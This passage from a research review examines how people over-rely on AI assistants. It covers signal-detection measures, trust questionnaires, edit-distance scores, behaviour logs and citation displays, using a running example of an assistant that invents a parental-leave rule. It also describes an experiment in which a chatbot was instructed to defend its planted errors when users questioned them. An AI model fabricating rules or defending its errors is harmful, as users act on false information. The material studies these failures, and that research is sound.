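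The last row pools ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. Its d′ and c are rough estimates from the average rates. By these estimates, people in those studies were about as sensitive as the employee but had the opposite bias, mostly keeping their own answers, including when the AI was right. All the tasks had two possible answers, and most used predictions from specialised software, so the results may not apply to assistants that write fluent prose. For four datasets, Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people changed their minds by comparing groups with and without AI.

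A bias towards accepting the AI's answers helps when the AI is usually more accurate than the user and can hurt when the user is usually more accurate, so a criterion of −0.46 is not a fault in itself. Unlike the rational benchmark, signal detection does not show how much better the user could have done with the cues she had.

### A quiz with a polite chatbot

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2024), in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, used signal detection to study how students respond to invented answers. Their 196 participants took a hard quiz of 30 multiple-choice questions. Some worked alone, and the others saw prepared replies from a simulated chatbot, worded either neutrally or politely. The chatbot was right on 21 questions and wrong on 9, and each wrong answer matched one of the question's four options. In one wrong reply, it credited Hearst Castle to an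 invented immigrant named Giancarlo Fabbroni instead of its architect, Julia Morgan.

Students got 39% right without the chatbot, 68% with the neutral version and 69% with the polite one. Pak and colleagues report that polite wording made students modestly more sensitive and more cautious, based on two measures that don't assume normally distributed data. Sensitivity rose from 0.79 to 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bias rose from 0.10 to 0.20, where positive values mean caution.

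These figures seem to be calculated from the wrong rates. The published hit rates were 64% for the neutral version and 62% for the polite one, and the false-alarm rates were 25% and 20%. If students in the polite group had followed only 62% of the right replies, they could have scored at most 67% on the quiz, but they scored higher. The rates make sense only as shares of all 30 questions, whereas signal detection requires the share of right replies that students followed and the share of wrong replies that they followed. The published sensitivity and bias match the results of the standard formulas when the uncorrected rates are used.

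Dividing by the correct totals gives a different picture:

| Chatbot | Right replies accepted | Wrong replies accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 91% | 83% | 0.40 | −1.17 |
| Polite | 89% | 67% | 0.77 | −0.82 |

These are approximations from group averages, but they suggest that politeness helped more than the paper reports. They also show that both groups were strongly inclined to accept the chatbot's answers, whereas the published figures indicate mild caution.

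Politeness may not be the cause, because the polite version of the Hearst Castle reply also hinted at doubt. It ended with the remark that the story "warrants polite further inquiry", which the neutral version left out. By contrast, Yazan and colleagues found that people agreed with wrong answers more often when a chatbot was friendly. Students also did not answer before seeing the chatbot's reply, so the rates include cases where they would have picked the same option anyway.

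### When the user has no answer of her own

The framework assumes the user can make her own prediction. The conference version of the paper by Guo and colleagues requires her to make it before she sees the AI's, while another version requires only that she be able to make one. In everyday use, the employee may meet neither condition. She asks the assistant about split leave because she doesn't know the answer. Without her own answer, there is no disagreement from which to calculate a reliance level.

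If she searches the handbook first, she can predict that it doesn't cover split leave. That answers a question about what the handbook says, but she still has no view about what the company allows. A researcher could record her answer as "I don't know" and compare it with the assistant's reply. The result then depends on the scoring. In the earlier example, the HR office confirmed 12 of the assistant's 30 answers to gap questions. If each right answer earns a point and wrong answers lose nothing, accepting all 30 earns 12 points and declining them all earns none, so a rational decision-maker would accept every answer, including 18 false rules. If each wrong answer also loses a point, accepting all 30 gives a score of −6, so declining them all is better.

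More generally, if a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and declining scores zero, accepting is worthwhile only when the chance that the answer is right exceeds L ÷ (1 + L). If 12 out of 30 answers are right, or 40%, accepting is worthwhile only when the penalty is less than two-thirds of a point. For its benchmark to be meaningful, a study of gap questions therefore needs a penalty that reflects how much a mistake would harm the user.

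The employee also needs some way to estimate the chance that the assistant is right, and one source is its track record. Fok and Weld point out that she can use an overall record only to decide whether to always follow the assistant or always follow her own judgment, so it can't help them do better together than the better one would alone. She needs a record for each type of question. They compare this to a photographer who uses a camera's automatic exposure but overrides it in snow, where it tends to fail.

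In the handbook example, she could discover such a pattern with a few checks. If she checked three randomly chosen answers that came without a passage, all three would be wrong 64% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time for answers with a passage. But she has to notice that these are different types of question and track them separately. Blanchard and colleagues call doubt based on the type of content "category-based skepticism", and found no study comparing how closely people scrutinise different types.

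### Visible cues

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that people may decide better with a less accurate AI if its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones more clearly. The passage cue has a similar effect in the handbook example. With the cue, a rational decision-maker scores 0.82 using an assistant that is right in 60 of the 100 disagreements, but would score only 0.70 using an assistant that was right in 70 and gave no cue.

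When there is no passage, the employee could ask the question again and see whether the answer changes. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, turn this idea into a series of tests for cases where nobody can look up the right answer. They ask a model to choose between two options, then repeat the question, reword it without changing its meaning, add plausible details, and move it to a related situation. They consider a recommendation more broadly supported if it stays the same through more of these changes. If it changes when the question is repeated or reworded, they consider it unsupported.

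Recommendations that passed more tests also tended to get more agreement among people asked independently, and this relationship was significant in six of seven models. The tests provided information that the models' stated confidence did not. However, Vardi and Sedoc distinguish support from truth. If the assistant tells an employee on Monday that each block of leave must be at least two weeks, and on Tuesday that it must be at least four, the employee has good reason to think it is guessing. But even an assistant that says two weeks every time may only be repeating a rule that is common at other companies.

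### Stakes and the cost of checking

In Guo and colleagues' framework, the decision-maker can only choose between two answers, but the employee can also ask HR. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tests how language models rely on imperfect partners. It includes options like asking HR by defining calibrated reliance as choosing the actions with the lowest total expected cost, a standard that also works for people.

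Suppose there is a 40% chance that the split-leave rule is real. Planning around a false rule would cost the employee $1,000 in lost pay, missing out on a real one would cost her $300, and writing to HR would take $10 worth of her time. The assistant's explanation that pension contributions "vest" when she gains a permanent right to them is 98% likely to be right, and she would lose $50 by either accepting it if it is wrong or rejecting it if it is right.

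| Action | Split leave | Meaning of "vest" |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the answer | 0.60 × $1,000 = $600 | 0.02 × $50 = $1 |
| Ignore it | 0.40 × $300 = $120 | 0.98 × $50 = $49 |
| Check it | $10 | $10 |

She should check the leave rule and accept the explanation, although the handbook supports neither. If the form is due at midnight and she can't reach HR, ignoring the rule is better than accepting it.

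She doesn't need a precise estimate to reach this conclusion, because with these costs, checking the leave rule is best whenever the chance that it is real is between about 3% and 99%. This partly answers the objection that users can't rely reasonably on an assistant without evidence of its error rate. They need that evidence to accept an answer unchecked, but they can often tell without it that they should check.

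A worker who has to guess how often AI output is wrong should guess high. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a worker who decides how long to check AI output. If she thinks errors are m times rarer than they really are, her loss is proportional to m − 1 − ln m. This expression equals 1.61 if she thinks errors are four times rarer than they are, and 0.64 if she thinks they are four times more common. The second loss is smaller because unnecessary checking does less harm than missed errors. But nobody can check everything. In *PA-User* (2026), a simulation of people using AI-generated content, each check uses up some of the user's limited effort, so the simulated user weighs the stakes and her trust in the source before checking.

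Spending more time on checking helps only if the checks can reveal the error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes that early checks catch obvious mistakes and that deeper ones, such as consulting an expert, take more and more effort. For the leave rule, another hour reading the handbook would add almost nothing, but a message to HR could answer the question.

This also limits how useful the assistant's answer is. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that an AI tool is worthwhile when checking its output takes much less effort than producing it, but not when checking takes nearly as much effort as making the decision. The employee can check a grounded answer by glancing at the cited page, which is much quicker than searching the whole handbook. To check the split-leave rule, she has to ask HR the same question she asked the assistant.

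## Measuring trust, checking and the use of generated text

So far the employee has given one answer per question, which a researcher could mark right or wrong. Much everyday work with an assistant doesn't take this form. She might ask it to draft a message to her manager about her leave, question one sentence, change a few words and send the result. The researcher would have no first answer to compare with the message, which may mix claims the handbook supports with claims it doesn't.

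Blanchard and colleagues divide what happens in such cases into skepticism, verification and reliance. Skepticism means recognising that a reply may be wrong or need checking. Attempted verification is distinct from successful verification, because a person may check a reply and still miss the error. All eighteen studies in their review examine reliance, and ten examine it alone. Only six examine verification, and two examine skepticism.

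A measure of reliance alone can't show how the employee came to ask for two blocks of leave:

| What she does | Doubts the reply | Checks it | Check settles the question | Leave form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the reply for a handbook rule | No | No | – | Two blocks |
| Suspects a guess, but the form is due at midnight | Yes | No | – | Two blocks |
| Searches the handbook, finds no ban and takes that as permission | Yes | Yes | No | Two blocks |
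| Writes to HR, which confirms the rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two blocks |

A study that collected only the forms would treat these cases as the same behaviour, although different remedies would help. In the first case, she needs to learn that the rule isn't in the handbook. In the second, she already suspects that it isn't and needs someone to ask. In the fourth, nothing needs fixing, and she has arguably relied on HR.

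### Trust questionnaires

Asking people how much they trust an assistant takes little effort and works for any kind of output. Participants typically rate their agreement with a series of statements, and researchers average the ratings, often after reversing the scores for negative statements such as "I am wary of the AI".

That average may combine two different attitudes. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski et al., 2024) tested the questionnaire that AI researchers use most (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000). In the study, 1,485 people watched and rated interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, and their answers fitted two scales, one for trust and one for distrust, better than a single scale. An employee who trusts the assistant to find the right page but distrusts its guesses about company practice could score high on both. A single average would put her in the middle, the same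 as someone with no strong views.

Trust scores are somewhat related to behaviour. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent AI use, reports that a three-item trust scale predicted people's intention to rely on a system. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in the AI's competence was the only kind of trust that predicted whether people relied on it, and the effect was modest (standardised coefficient 0.21).

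People sometimes follow an assistant's advice even when they give it a low trust score. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants rated a consistently wrong assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet followed its advice on 61% of the final questions. Some of this agreement may be coincidence, since each question had only two options. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted teaching staff more than AI but still used AI heavily. One gave a practical reason: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

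Researchers can also mistake satisfaction for trust that the assistant has earned. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which people choosing a car preferred an AI search tool to ordinary search even when it led them to less accurate decisions. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that people may check a chatbot's answers routinely, without first distrusting it, much as an accountant might check a trusted colleague's figures.

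Asking people whether they check AI answers also has problems. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people leaned slightly towards agreeing that they often double-checked AI answers (average rating 3.41), and were close to neutral on a statement that they don't fact-check unless an answer seems obviously false (3.12). Someone who remembers checking a few important answers could honestly agree with both statements.

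### Counting the edits to a draft

When people start from a generated draft, researchers can measure how much of it survives. *PaperTrail* (2026), which tested a tool that lowered people's trust but left this measure almost unchanged, used the formula:

Reliance = 1 − (edits ÷ words in the longer text)

The researchers counted edits using the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of words one must add, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final text. They first reduced words to their base forms and dropped very common ones such as "the" and "into", but kept words such as "not". A score of 1 means no edits, and 0 means that no word of the draft stayed in place.

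Suppose the assistant drafts this sentence for a note to colleagues: "The handbook allows employees to split parental leave into two blocks." The eight words that count are handbook, allow, employee, split, parental, leave, two and block.

| Final sentence | Calculation | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| The draft, unchanged | 1 − 0 ÷ 8 | 1.00 |
| "The handbook does not mention splitting parental leave into two blocks." | 1 − 2 ÷ 8 | 0.75 |
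| "New parents can take their time off in two separate periods." | 1 − 8 ÷ 8 | 0.00 |

In the second row, the employee finds the gap in the handbook and removes the invented rule, yet scores 0.75. In the third, she keeps the invented rule but changes the wording, and scores zero. *PaperTrail* chose the measure to find out whether people physically edited the text, and it does capture that, but not whether they accepted the claims.

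A high score can also mean that the draft was good. If the handbook supported every sentence, leaving the text alone would be the right decision, so interpreting the score requires a separate check of which statements the handbook supports.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) used a simpler measure, the share of the final essay's characters that came from the AI. This share falls when people add their own text, even if they keep every word the AI wrote. If the employee pastes in a 200-character rule and writes 800 characters around it, her reliance is 0.2, even though the only sentence that matters may be the invented rule. Recording what people did with each passage therefore helps, as Ashktorab and colleagues did when they distinguished copying and appending text from editing or correcting it.

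### Similarity to a suggestion

Edit distance makes less sense when someone starts with a blank page and an AI suggestion beside it. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, measured how much such a suggestion influences what people write. Their 47 participants read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years" and completed an analytical task and a creative one. The AI offered a full answer for the analytical task and a list of bullet points for the creative one.

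Both texts were about the same story, so they would have been similar even without influence. Welzel and Vincent therefore also scored the responses of people who had worked without AI, comparing them with a suggestion they had never seen.

| Measure | What it compares | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | Distinct words that both texts use ÷ distinct words that either uses | 0.093 | 0.108 |
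| Structural similarity | Words labelled by part of speech | 0.025 | 0.042 |
| Semantic similarity | Numerical representations of meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 |
| Sentiment match | Positive, negative or neutral tone | 0.040 | 0.092 |

People who saw the AI's suggestion scored 0.676 and people who never saw it scored 0.642, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 0.676 alone therefore does not show that people borrowed heavily from the AI's ideas. The other three differences were statistically significant, though only just for Jaccard similarity (p = 0.050).

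Most of the effect came from the analytical task. In the creative task, only the sentiment match rose significantly. Welzel and Vincent suggest that bullet points leave writers more freedom than a full answer, but each kind of help was given in a different task, so the task itself could explain the difference.

The researchers call what they measured adoption and reserve "overreliance" for cases where adoption does harm. The distinction matters here because they had checked the suggestions for accuracy, so borrowing from them did not mean accepting errors. People can also borrow in ways these measures may not detect. For 37 of the 47 responses written with AI, the writers reported using the suggestion, more often for direction than for wording.

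Word overlap has the same weakness as edit distance. The corrected sentence about the handbook shares 7 of 15 distinct words with the assistant's draft (0.47), while the paraphrase that keeps the invented rule shares 1 of 21 (0.05). A measure of meaning should score the paraphrase higher, but it may also rate the correction as similar to the draft, because both are about splitting parental leave.

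If an employee's answer matches a draft grounded in the handbook, she may have taken it from the draft or from the handbook itself. An invented detail is easier to trace. If she writes that both blocks must fall within a year of the birth, and the handbook contains no such condition, she probably got it from the assistant.

### Recording what people do on screen

Researchers can use this kind of tracing deliberately by planting errors and counting how many reach the final text. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, did this with 77 people from two universities, and also recorded how they worked. Participants used a chatbot built on GPT-4 for three tasks, with 15 minutes for each attempt:

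- They ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in the desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot gave a plausible but wrong ranking. The overreliance score was how much further participants were from the experts' ranking when they had its help.
- They summarised a 700-word scientific article. The chatbot's summary contained 11 altered facts, such as that sneezing flushes out "cells" instead of "particulates". The score was the share of these errors in the participant's summary.
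- They planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot supplied 20 false facts, such as wrong admission prices, and the score was the share that ended up in the itinerary.

Participants could catch the errors by using their own knowledge in the first task, by reading the article in the second and by searching the web in the third. The researchers told the chatbot to defend its errors if challenged.

A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, deleting, copying, pasting, switches between windows and pauses of more than three seconds. Liu and colleagues cut the logs into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and converted each action into 37 numbers. A neural network compressed each window into a short code from which it could reconstruct the original, so windows with similar actions received similar codes. The researchers grouped these codes with a clustering algorithm and gave each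 window its participant's overreliance score for the whole task.

This produced 154 clusters. The researchers kept the 54 whose scores held up on data that they had set aside. In 18 of those, overreliance was significantly high or low. They then read the most typical sequences in the clusters, compared them with what participants said about their strategies, and described five patterns:

| Pattern | Task | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
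|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six pastes a minute, often whole paragraphs, with no editing | One to three pastes a minute, sometimes with edits |
| Reading the task first | Article, trip | Not seen | Scrolling and pausing on the task page at the start |
| Returning to the chatbot | Ranking | Back to its reply for each item | One look at its reply, then the ranking without it |
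| Locating and editing | Article | Fast scrolling, then one long copy or paste | Careful cursor placement and small changes |
| Pausing before a prompt | Ranking | A long pause, then a follow-up question to the chatbot | Not seen |

The last pattern, seen in only nine people, is the closest to skepticism. They asked questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" and then accepted the chatbot's defence of its ranking. One wrote that it "convinced me". They had noticed a problem but raised it with the same chatbot that had made the error, as the employee would if she asked the assistant whether it was sure about split leave. A final score alone would not distinguish them from people who had never doubted the chatbot.

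Some of the other patterns are weaker evidence of overreliance than they seem. Anyone who pastes whole paragraphs containing planted errors and leaves them unedited will have those errors in the itinerary, so the copying pattern and the score partly measure the same thing. If the replies were accurate, copying them would be an efficient way to plan a trip. Someone who returns to the chatbot for each item may just have trouble remembering a list of 15.

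The setting also encouraged people to use the chatbot. Participants had limited time and were told to complete the tasks with it and take the experiment seriously, or risk a reduction in pay. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure, motivation and expertise could all produce similar logs, and that they have too little data to predict overreliance from behaviour. Windows that start one second apart also overlap almost entirely, so a few people could account for much of a cluster.

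A log of clicks can't show what someone is reading. In *RelEYEance*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used eye tracking during an AI-assisted monitoring task, because results alone might not show whether users had properly verified the AI's messages. Gaze is ambiguous too. The employee who spends two minutes on the parental leave page may be checking the rule carefully, or she may be confused by the page or distracted. Asking people to think aloud would help distinguish these possibilities, but it can change how they work. When Liu and colleagues piloted it, unsupervised participants stopped talking, and supervised ones had more to keep in mind.

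### Testing the wording of a reply

Another approach hides the answer and tests how people respond to the words that introduce it. *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) used this approach in nine studies with 450 participants. People saw a question, such as "What is the capital of Estonia?", and the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". They then chose whether to rely on the unseen answer or look it up later. They gained points for relying on a right answer, lost points for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking it up. Points did not affect their pay.

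An earlier version (2024) describes three of the experiments in detail, each with 50 people. In one, participants relied on confident wording about 95% of the time and on weak wording, such as "I think it might be...", about 10% of the time. They relied on moderate wording, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", about five percentage points more often when the AI otherwise sounded unsure than when it otherwise sounded certain. People also relied on confident replies more often for college mathematics (90% of the time) than for law (83%).

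The abstract of the 2025 paper reports that polite openings such as "I'm happy to help!" lead people to see a model as more competent and rely on it 30% more. In the 2024 version, the 30% figure comes from comparing groups of participants whose impressions of the AI's competence had changed by different amounts. The greetings themselves raised reliance by only 1.68% on average.

Participants saw no answers, so the test separates the effect of the wording from the plausibility of the content. They also had no chance to notice an error, so the results aren't a rate of overreliance. Choosing to look something up took no time because participants never had to do it, whereas the employee would have to search the handbook or wait for a reply from HR.

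The test also leaves out the kind of reply she received, a plain statement with no expression of certainty ("Employees may split parental leave into two blocks"). Zhou and colleagues excluded such statements because earlier work had found that people rarely override them.

### Counting doubts in real conversations

Logs of real conversations avoid artificial tasks, but they contain only what people typed. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with its assistant Claude from one week in January 2026. About 12% produced a document, a piece of code or another finished output. In those, users were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (3.1 points). Polished output may discourage questions, but Anthropic notes that users may also have tested the result elsewhere or been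 doing work where factual precision mattered less.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied a larger collection of conversations, recorded up to October 2025, most of them with ChatGPT. They paired each AI answer with the user's next message and used a language model to classify the 368,644 messages that responded to a checkable claim or recommendation. A message counted as checking if it asked for evidence or confirmation ("Are you sure?") and as challenging if it disputed the answer or offered a correction. Together these made up 28.7% of the messages, and all the others counted as accepting.

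When a human reviewer looked at 200 messages of each kind, the model's label was right for 89% of the checks and 92% of the challenges. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges it had missed.

The doubts were concentrated in certain conversations. In the most doubtful tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the answers. A user who had just questioned one answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but mostly because conversations differed from one another. When Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, the link was close to zero in this group and only a few points in longer conversations. Yazan and colleagues similarly found that checking depended mainly on the person. The subject may also matter, since in Biswas and Lin's data conversations full of doubts were more common in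 technical help (14%) than in writing (5%).

The 28.7% average covers only checking addressed to the assistant, which may repeat the same mistake, so it does not measure the share of answers that people verify. If the employee asks "Are you sure?" and gets the same invented rule again, she has questioned the answer but gained no independent evidence. If she writes to HR and then carries on chatting, the log records her as accepting the answer. But a user who challenges the assistant may have just looked up the answer elsewhere.

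The count also leaves out every answer the user didn't reply to, including the last one in a conversation, which may well be the one she acts on. If the employee asks one question about split leave, reads the reply and fills in her form, she isn't counted.

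## Showing where each statement comes from

The employee might have stopped before filling in her form if the screen had shown that the split-leave rule did not come from the handbook. Designers have tried showing where statements come from at several levels of detail. The least detailed design lists the documents under the reply. Many assistants attach a citation to each sentence, and some display the cited passage. Research systems give more detail, either by matching each claim in an answer to claims in the documents or by labelling how each sentence uses its source.

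What the employee can learn from each design depends on how it handles a rule that the handbook lacks:

| Design | What may appear with the split-leave rule | What she must do to notice the gap |
|---|---|---|
| List of sources | "Benefits handbook" | Search the whole handbook |
| Citation per sentence | A link to the page on parental leave | Open the page and look for the rule |
| Supporting passage | A paragraph on parental leave that does not mention splitting | Compare it with the reply |
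| Claim-by-claim matching | A mark showing that nothing in the handbook matches | Notice the mark and understand it |
| Label for quotation, summary or inference | "Inference", with a link to a sentence about leave | Decide whether the inference follows |

An assistant could also leave out the citation when it finds no support. The employee would then have to notice that a link is missing and guess why.

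### Citations raise trust even when they are random

Citations can reassure people who never look at them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, while others saw one or five. The citations appeared as small numbers, and moving the mouse over a number showed its web address. For 87 of the 197 people with citations, the software drew the addresses at random from other participants' questions, so they had nothing to do with the answer.

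People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones, and people can't tell the two apart without checking. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, and even this is a generous count because moving the mouse over a citation number counted as checking.

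When people checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations. The difference was not statistically significant, so the citations no longer seemed to help. But people may have checked these answers because they already doubted them.

The relevant citations did not show where the answers came from either. Ding and colleagues searched Google for pages related to each finished answer and attached the top results, which the chatbot had never used.

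The experiment measured stated trust, not what people did with the answers. It still suggests a risk for the employee, because a link to the parental leave page looks the same whether it sits next to "twelve weeks", which the page supports, or the split-leave rule, which it doesn't.

### Sources help more than explanations when the answer is wrong

A design that raises trust could still help people reject wrong answers if enough of them use it to check the answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Before answering each one, they read a reply from a fictitious assistant called Theta, which was right on half of the questions. Some replies included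 a paragraph of explanation, some three links to web pages, and some both.

| Theta's reply | Participants agreed when Theta was right | Participants agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

When Theta gave answers without explanations or sources, people agreed more often with the wrong answers than with the right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

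Many assistants give an explanation and sources together. When people saw both, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw the answer alone. Removing the explanation would make people less likely to accept wrong answers, but also less likely to accept right ones. On these averages, showing only sources would lead to more correct final answers only if the assistant is right less than about 57% of the time. This threshold is rough, since people might treat a more accurate assistant differently. But it suggests that one format may not suit every question about the handbook, because an assistant can be right on nearly all the questions the handbook answers and on fewer than half of the rest.

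Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta gave a wrong answer with sources, people who opened at least one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. The people who opened sources may already have been more careful. Even they usually gave Theta's wrong answer, although the linked pages were real and mostly accurate.

Twenty-nine participants wrote that they had gone against Theta because it gave no sources, and one called the absence of links "a red flag". Distrusting answers without sources was a poor rule in the experiment, because right and wrong answers lacked them equally often. It would work better for the employee if her assistant cited the handbook only when it had found support there.

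A citation often doesn't mean that the assistant got the information from the cited source, as *Cited but Unused* showed, but users may assume that it does. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and one of them said that a citation implies the assistant is giving the information "because it came from this source".

People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70% of the time, compared with 83% when it did not). Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers did so. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so some of the difference may be due to the three questions in which they occurred. Contradictions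 are also unlikely to help the employee, because an invented rule about two blocks of leave can be consistent with itself.

### Showing the evidence without a verdict

An assistant can show the relevant passage on the screen instead of a link that most people ignore. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Participants judged whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning, and given a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups of about 70 people saw different parts of this output.

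The main results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. Its verdicts were right for about 60% of them, so people had good reason not to follow it blindly.

One group saw the search results and the selected quotations but not the verdict. The quotations helped when the verdict was right. This group judged 79.3% of those sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the quotations did no measurable harm. The group judged 64.0% correctly, compared with 61.5% for people without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

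Fuller assistance increased both the benefit and the harm. People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict judged 86% of the sentences correctly when the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than people without help when it was wrong. Search results without selected quotations made no significant difference in either case, so much of the benefit seems to come from selecting the few relevant sentences for the reader.

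These results agree with Kim and colleagues' finding that text arguing for an answer made people more likely to accept it, whether or not it was right. A quotation leaves more of the judgement to the reader. However, Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the quotations may have been sound even when the fact-checker drew the wrong conclusion from them, so their results don't show what people do when the evidence itself is misleading.

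They also do not show how well people recognise that evidence is missing. Participants could rate a sentence "Unsupported", but the analysis counted this as "Inaccurate", so someone who correctly reported finding no support for a true sentence was marked wrong. This difference is essential for the employee, because the paragraph on parental leave is genuine and accurate, and her task is to notice that it does not mention splitting.

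The benefit of the quotations also disappeared with practice. In a later round, the unaided accuracy of participants from the same pool had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of 1,918 sentences. Quotations no longer helped them significantly on the difficult sentences, and the full output with its confidence score made them less accurate than people without help. An employee who reads her benefits handbook twice a year is probably more like the participants in the earlier rounds, but a benefits officer who uses the assistant every day may not be.

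### Matching claims one by one

A reader who sees a passage still has to compare it with the answer. *PaperTrail*, a system for questions about research papers, does part of this comparison automatically:

1. Before anyone asks a question, a language model goes through the papers paragraph by paragraph and lists their claims. Each claim has to be a single statement that a reader can understand without its context. The software then links it to similar sentences in the paper, which serve as evidence.
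2. When a user asks a question, one model writes an answer from the papers. Another model splits that answer into claims and the evidence offered for them.
3. The software narrows the papers' claims down to those relevant to the question, and a model pairs them with claims in the answer that mean the same. The software also flags evidence in the answer that is too unlike the evidence in the papers.

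The display separates the relevant claims from the papers into those the answer includes and those it omits, and a bar shows how many it includes. Ordinary citations can't reveal omissions because they are attached only to what the answer contains. In the handbook case, this kind of display could show the employee that the reply left out the thirty-day notice period.

A claim without a match is harder to interpret. In tests on two collections of scientific text, the extraction step found 62% and 88% of the claims on the reference lists. The lower figure may partly reflect errors in its list, which another language model wrote. But when the system overlooks a claim in a paper, an answer based on that claim can appear unsupported. *PaperTrail* adds that users cannot easily tell whether a flag means the model made a mistake or the collection of papers doesn't cover the point. The employee would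 face the same uncertainty about a mark beside the split-leave rule.

To test *PaperTrail*, its developers asked 26 researchers at NASA to edit two drafts about Mars missions, each about 300 words long. The researchers used *PaperTrail* for one draft and, for the other, an interface that showed the source passage behind each highlighted sentence in a chatbot's reply. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of provenance and did not include an interface without any.

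| Average result | Source passages | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (1 = draft left unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability score | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The differences in trust (d = 0.44, a little under half a standard deviation) and usability were statistically significant, but the other two were not. People who trusted the model more tended to edit less when they had source passages, but this relationship disappeared with *PaperTrail*.

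Time pressure is one likely reason lower trust did not lead to more editing. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, and a reply to a new question took about 90 seconds. More than half the participants mentioned a lack of time. One didn't believe everything the tool produced but "figured it was close enough to complete the task at hand".

The test's design may be another reason. *PaperTrail* marked claims in the chatbot's replies, while the reliance score counted changes to a draft a model had written beforehand. A participant could spot an unsupported claim in the chat, decide not to use it, and leave the draft as it was. Nobody checked whether the edits made the drafts more accurate, so the unchanged score doesn't prove that people overrelied. With only 26 participants, the study could also have missed a modest change in behaviour.

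### Finding the sentences that produce an answer

None of these displays establishes which sentences led the model to its answer, and asking the model is not a reliable way to find out. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) had three models list the sentences behind an answer, then asked the original question again with only those sentences as the source. The answer was the same in 53% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may do better.

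The researchers propose a stricter standard, in which a set of sentences counts as verifiable provenance if the same model, given the same question and only those sentences, produces an equivalent answer. The set is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. Their software, BLIP, first ranks blocks of the document by relevance and finds a small group of blocks that is enough to reproduce the answer. It then removes sentences from that group as long as the answer stays the same. In tests on three collections of documents, the remaining sentences made up about 3% to 8% of the text on average. With the recommended settings, finding them cost little more than asking the original question.

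Eight people tried the results on police records, legal and financial documents, and scientific papers. They rated BLIP's passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness on average, compared with 3.1 for passages chosen by an ordinary similarity search. When they had no useful passage, they often searched the document for keywords, typically running two searches and skimming 18 matches. The study did not measure whether the passages led people to accept fewer wrong answers, and eight people would be too few to settle that.

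A passage may not support an answer even if the model reproduces the answer from it. Suppose the assistant invents the split-leave rule whenever it reads the handbook's paragraph on parental leave. That paragraph would meet the standard, because the model gives the same answer from it. Lin and colleagues recognise this problem and distinguish provenance, as they define it, from a passage that would lead a human reader to the same answer.

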